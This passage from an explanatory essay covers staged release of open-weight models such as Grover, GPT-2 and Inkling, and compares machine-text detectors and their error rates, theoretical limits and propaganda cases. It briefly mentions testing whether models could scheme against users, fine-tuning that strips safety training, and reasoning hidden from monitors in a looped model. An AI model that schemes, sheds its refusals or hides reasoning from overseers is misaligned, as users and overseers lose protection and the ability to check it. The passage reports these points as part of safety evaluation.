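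The next generation followed a similar pattern. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), dated November 5, offered the new model only through Tinker, the company's service for running and fine-tuning models. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety tests were complete. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) calculated that publishing the weights would make it the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China.

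The intervals are much shorter than in 2019:

| Model | First announced or offered | Full weights public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | February 2019 | November 2019 | Nine months |
| Grover-Mega | June 2019 | September 17, 2019 | About three months |
| Inkling-Small | July 15, 2026 | July 30, 2026 | 15 days |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5, 2026 | Planned for the following week | About a week |

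A week may be long enough to finish tests already under way, but it leaves little time to see how people misuse a model, which was a large part of the purpose of OpenAI's intervals. Thinking Machines argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that AI improves so fast that, with slow stages, defenders would learn about models that no longer matter. The company also says that release is irreversible, and that at each step it will choose "the most open option the evidence supports".

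Zellers's three reasons all have counterparts in Thinking Machines' policy. In 2019 he argued that Grover was too weak to do much damage. Thinking Machines instead asks whether a model adds material risk beyond that of open-weight models people can already download, a comparison often called marginal risk. The Grover team made a simple version of this comparison in September 2019, when it pointed to other large models that were already public.

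Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already easy to get. Over many releases the test can be too permissive, because each model may add only a little risk and then become part of the baseline for the next. Thinking Machines treats a good result on this test as necessary but not sufficient. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

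The evidence behind the decision is much better than it was for Grover. The company tested the first two Inkling models itself and had four outside organisations check, among other things, whether the models could help with weapons and cyberattacks or might scheme against their users. It also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, since anyone with the weights can remove a model's safety training. These versions did no better on the weapons and hacking tests than existing open-weight models. Zellers and colleagues tested Grover much as they had built it, and the Middlebury researchers were the ones who showed how much fine-tuning could change a generator.

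Thinking Machines has also built something close to the compromise that Zellers rejected. On Tinker, researchers can fine-tune a model with their own data and training methods while the company keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can withdraw access. This weakens but doesn't refute his claim that limited access must either fail to stop misuse or hamper research. The company concedes that fine-tuning access allows more misuse than query access alone. It also wants vetted safety researchers to be able to examine its models' internals, and it credits earlier work on open weights with showing how easily a user can remove a model's refusals.

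The defensive case for releasing a model is different for software than for fake news. A detector of machine-written text needs updating as generators improve. If a model helps someone find a security flaw, the owner can repair it, and the repair keeps working when a stronger model comes along. But attackers can use the same model against the many systems whose owners are slow to make repairs, and Thinking Machines says it is uncertain which side gains more.

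The company is also studying whether it can remove some dangerous knowledge before release. Much of a model's knowledge of biology, for instance, comes from particular documents, and early research suggests that leaving the most dangerous ones out of training does little harm to its other abilities. Zellers couldn't remove Grover's dangerous ability in the same way, because its skill at writing news was supposed to make it a good detector.

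Monitoring is a newer problem. On November 20, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop. Constantin (2026) explains in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* that the model passes each token through its middle layers three times, so it can reason for longer while writing less. The company cautioned that this matters for monitoring because less of the reasoning appears as text that a person could check.

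Zellers wanted shared rules, but at least in this case, little has come of that. Thinking Machines consults outside testers but still decides for itself when to publish. Its policy doesn't specify what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next or what would stop a release, though the company has promised a more detailed framework that will.

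## Are strong generators the best detectors, according to later research?

Zellers's conclusion that the best defence against Grover is Grover includes the narrow claim that a generator is good at detecting its own text. The case for releasing strong generators holds only if they are also the best detectors of other models' text and if finding machine-written articles helps against false ones. Later research gives the narrow claim some support, but strong generators have turned out to be unremarkable detectors of other models' text, and a good detector of machine-written text can miss false news entirely.

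### RoBERTa against GPT-2

The first contrary result came from OpenAI in 2019. Solaiman and colleagues built detectors by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a Facebook model that learns by filling in blanks, as BERT does, and isn't designed to generate text. They trained it on GPT-2's output and on web pages, then tested it on equal numbers of each. It labelled about 95% of texts correctly when the generator was the largest GPT-2, which had more than four times as many weights as the larger RoBERTa. RoBERTa also consistently beat a GPT-2 detector of the same size.

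OpenAI explained its result by saying that a model that doesn't have to generate text can use the words on both sides of a gap. Zellers and colleagues had suspected the opposite, that reading from left to right helps detection. Neither experiment settles which explanation is right, because the models also differed in their training data. But OpenAI's result shows that the best detector of a generator's text doesn't have to be a generator.

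GPT-2 was an even worse detector without fine-tuning. OpenAI had the largest version calculate how probable each text was and flagged the probable ones, which was 83% to 85% accurate on text written with top-k sampling. A simple program that counted words and word pairs scored 93% to 97% on the same kind of text. On text from a generator fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, the original GPT-2's accuracy fell to 76%.

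A detector's accuracy depended heavily on its training examples. A RoBERTa detector trained only on top-k text from the largest GPT-2 was about 99% accurate on top-k text but only about 50% accurate on freely sampled text, no better than guessing. One trained on nucleus-sampled text from the same model was at least 94% accurate on every size of GPT-2 and every sampling method tested. Training on a small generator's text worked less well against larger generators. Defenders therefore benefit from having a strong generator to produce training examples, even if they build the detector from a different model.

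### Scoring text with an open model

Some detectors need no examples at all. DetectGPT, published in 2023, relies on a pattern in how models write: a generator's text tends to sit near a local peak of probability, so changing a few words usually makes it less probable. Changes to human writing have a less consistent effect. The method works as follows:

1. A scoring model calculates the log-probability of the text x.
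2. A second model blanks out some of the words and fills them in again, producing k slightly different versions, x̃₁ to x̃ₖ.
3. The program subtracts the versions' average log-probability from that of the original: d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) × Σ log p(x̃ᵢ).
4. If d(x) is above a chosen threshold, the program labels the text machine-written.

DetectGPT was designed to use the suspected generator as the scoring model, but a defender often doesn't know which generator an adversary used or can't get its probabilities. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023), Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues therefore tested 23 scoring models on text from 15 generators. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect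 detector gives 1.

Generators were usually good at detecting their own text, but their lead over other models was small. OPT-6.7B, a Facebook model with 6.7 billion weights, scored 0.91 on its own text, and an unrelated model with 125 million weights scored 0.86 on the same text. The best overall detector among the fully trained models was the smallest OPT, which also has 125 million weights. On average, it came within 0.07 of each generator's score on its own text. On ChatGPT's text it scored 0.81, compared with 0.58 for OPT-6.7B and 0.45 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Partly trained models did better than fully trained ones, and a detector's similarity to the generator in size or training data made little difference overall.

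Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that large models give high probabilities to human writing and to text from models at least as large as themselves, but not to text from smaller ones. A small model gives relatively high probabilities to almost any machine-written text, which makes it a better general detector. In *Stumbling Blocks* (2024), Wang, Feng and colleagues also noticed that stronger generators made poorer scoring models.

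The small OPT model was the best detector tested, but its AUROC of 0.81 is still too low to act on. The finding also applies only to models that score text without being fine-tuned for detection. When Zellers and colleagues fine-tuned Grover as a detector, the larger versions did better.

Binoculars, a 2024 method, made scoring much more accurate. An odd prompt can lead a model to write improbable text, which then looks human-written. Binoculars corrects for this with two related models. It divides how improbable the text is under one model by how improbable the other model's predictions are under that same model. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes one such pair, two versions of the open model Falcon with 7 billion weights each.

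### A shared test

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, compared 12 detectors on more than 6 million texts from 11 generators. They set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of human texts, then measured what share of machine-written texts it caught. These are the percentages for four of the detectors, before any attempt to disguise the text:

| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | All 11 generators |
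|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector (2019) | 96.3 | 53.7 | 33.8 | 56.7 |
| Binoculars | 68.9 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 79.6 |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 38.8 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 66.5 |
| Originality.ai (commercial) | 99.1 | 98.2 | 89.9 | 85.0 |

Binoculars caught 92% of GPT-4's texts without access to GPT-4's weights. Defenders may therefore need some open model, but it doesn't have to be the strongest one. The RoBERTa detector was trained on GPT-2's text and missed two-thirds of GPT-4's, so text from an old generator is poor training data for detecting a new one.

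Open models also produced some of the text that was hardest to detect. Chat versions were generally easier to detect than their base models, and a sampling setting that only the open models offered lowered detectors' accuracy by up to 38 points. Public weights let researchers find such a weakness but also let adversaries exploit it.

Having the strongest generator didn't guarantee a good detector either. In early 2023 OpenAI released an online detector, a GPT model fine-tuned to recognise text from 34 language models, but withdrew it that July, citing low accuracy. When Wang and colleagues disguised machine-written text by rewriting or altering it in various ways, detectors' performance fell by 35% on average.

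### How accurate are detectors now?

The best commercial detectors have improved a lot since then. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them on 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and on matching passages by four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.08% of the human news articles as AI-generated, Originality.ai 0.26% and GPTZero 1%. None of the three missed more than 2% of any model's news articles.

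Tests in 2026 gave similar results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human and 200 machine-written texts. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of both detectors on 495 human passages, and neither flagged any. The true rate of false flags could still be about 0.6% if the passages were independent, and possibly higher because they came from only 99 writers. A third detector, Originality.ai, flagged 4% of the passages overall and 10% of the fiction. All three caught at least 99% of passages that models had written from a simple prompt. When the models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% overall and at least 24% of the scientific writing. This matters for fake news because an adversary would often want to imitate a particular publication.

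Pangram trains its detector on human texts and closely matching machine-written ones, according to "Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews". The company can get such examples from any generator that accepts prompts, including commercial ones with secret weights. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" had warned that defenders would have little recourse if generators stayed private. Paid access seems to have been enough for detecting text that nobody has tried to disguise.

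Not every detector is this good. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several on academic writing from before ChatGPT, and they wrongly flagged anywhere from under 1% to nearly 100% of the human texts. Detectors that rely on predictable wording did worst, often flagging non-native writers. Results for the same detector can also conflict. Jabarian and Imas found that OpenAI's smaller RoBERTa detector flagged 78% of human news, even at the threshold that suited it best, while *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that it flagged under 7% of RAID's human texts. The two tests used different texts and thresholds, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the detector was also run or scored differently.

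Mixed authorship is harder to judge. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), a language model made extremely minor edits to human texts, and Pangram then flagged 43% of them and GPTZero 65%. Both companies now offer a "mixed" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) finds very few false alarms on essays from before ChatGPT when only the "AI" label counts, but counting "mixed" as well and accepting low-confidence results raised GPTZero's false-alarm rate about tenfold.

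### Why small error rates matter

Whether a moderator can trust an alarm depends on how common machine-written articles are. On the platform in the earlier examples, where 1% of 10,000 articles are machine-written, a detector with Grover's 92% accuracy would raise 92 correct alarms and 792 false ones:

92 / (92 + 792) ≈ 10%

Only about one alarm in ten would be correct. The table repeats the calculation with Jabarian and Imas's error rates for news.

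| Detector | Machine-written articles caught (of 100) | Human articles flagged (of 9,900) | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega (2019) | 92 | 792 | 10% |
| GPTZero (2025) | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| Originality.ai (2025) | 100 | 26 | 79% |
| Pangram (2025) | 100 | 8 | 93% |

The last three rows are probably optimistic, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds that worked best on their own test set. That set had only 300 human news articles, so one more mistake by Pangram would noticeably change its false-alarm rate. Still, the table shows why a fall in false alarms from 8% to 1% or less matters much more than it sounds. At RAID's 5% false-alarm rate, even a detector that caught every machine-written article would be right about only 17% of the articles it flagged.

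### Is there a limit to detection?

If machines learned to write exactly as people do, no detector could distinguish their writing from human writing by the text alone. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a formula that uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine-written text. TV is the largest difference, across all sets of possible texts, between the probability that a machine-written text falls in the set and the probability that a human-written one does. It is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

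A detector in effect picks a set of texts to flag. The share of machine-written texts it catches can therefore exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. Averaging that ceiling over every possible false-alarm rate gives a limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. At the same TV, a detector that flags 1% of human texts could catch at most 51% of machine-written ones.

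Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but object to applying it to one short text at a time. A platform can often examine many posts from the same account. If the posts are independent and all come from the same kind of writer, the TV between human and machine collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows. Longer texts help similarly. The number of samples needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving the TV between single texts requires about four times as many samples.

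The Middlebury researchers found something similar in 2019. Grover caught only a small share of the text from their fine-tuned models, but it almost never flagged human writing. As Solaiman and colleagues point out, if such a detector flags even 1% or 2% of a network's output, that is good reason to suspect the whole network. This helps less with a single article, or with an account that mixes human and machine-written posts.

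Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improved, but recent results suggest that it hasn't for ordinary output. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram's AUROC on news was at least 0.9999, which by the formula would require a TV of about 0.99. A likely reason is that training models to be helpful assistants gives them a recognisable style. An adversary who trains a model to imitate human writing could reduce TV.

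### Machine-written or false?

Detecting that an article is machine-written does not show whether it is true, an objection the NeurIPS reviewers had raised and Zellers and colleagues had partly conceded. Schuster and colleagues explained in 2019 that a language model writes in much the same style whether or not its claims are accurate. A detector will therefore flag articles by honest reporters who use AI as well as propaganda written with it.

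Legitimate use is now common. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It labelled 5.2% as machine-written and another 3.9% as mixed. Pangram employees took part in the study, but even at GPTZero's 1% error rate, false alarms would account for only about a tenth of the flagged articles. The share flagged was highest for weather reports, at 28%. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, only seven disclosed the use of AI.

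The label was still some guide to accuracy. Russell and colleagues found invented claims in 41% of the articles labelled fully machine-written, and those articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain such claims as human-written ones. An editor could reasonably use a detector to decide what to check first. But more than half of the machine-written articles had no invented claims, and the invented claims were mostly mistakes by ordinary newsrooms.

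### What propagandists have used

The best-documented case is DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied 22,889 of its articles from 2023 in *Generative propaganda* (2025). The site copied stories from other outlets almost word for word until September 20 of that year, when it began using AI to rewrite them with a slant. Some articles still contained notes from the model, including one that named OpenAI's GPT-3 and others that described the political tone the operators had asked for.

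The site's output rose to 2.4 times its earlier busy level, and it covered a wider range of topics. Wack and colleagues also had 880 Americans read articles about Ukraine from before and after the change. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones, and readers found the site equally credible. The researchers can't rule out that the operation also changed in other ways that September, such as hiring more staff.

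Most of these rewritten stories served to make the site look like a working news outlet, so that its operators could plant more than a dozen invented stories, mainly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated the invented story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. A detector could have helped to expose the site by flagging the rewritten articles, although before September 2023 it would have missed the whole site. It wouldn't have shown that the yacht story was false, and if a person wrote that story, there would have been no machine-written text to detect in it.

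DC Weekly didn't need released weights, because OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 while keeping the weights private. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel* describes five more influence operations that used OpenAI's models, none of which reached many people. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that a pro-Russian group was experimenting with AI while imitating outlets such as ABC and Politico. It also quotes an investigator who says AI has made it cheaper for new firms to offer propaganda services.

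These cases show that commercial services were enough for some propagandists, but not that most prefer them. OpenAI can see what its own customers do, while a company that releases a model for download has no record of what people do with their copies. DC Weekly's use of AI became known partly because its operators published the model's notes by mistake. Operations that use open weights are therefore probably undercounted, though nobody knows by how much.
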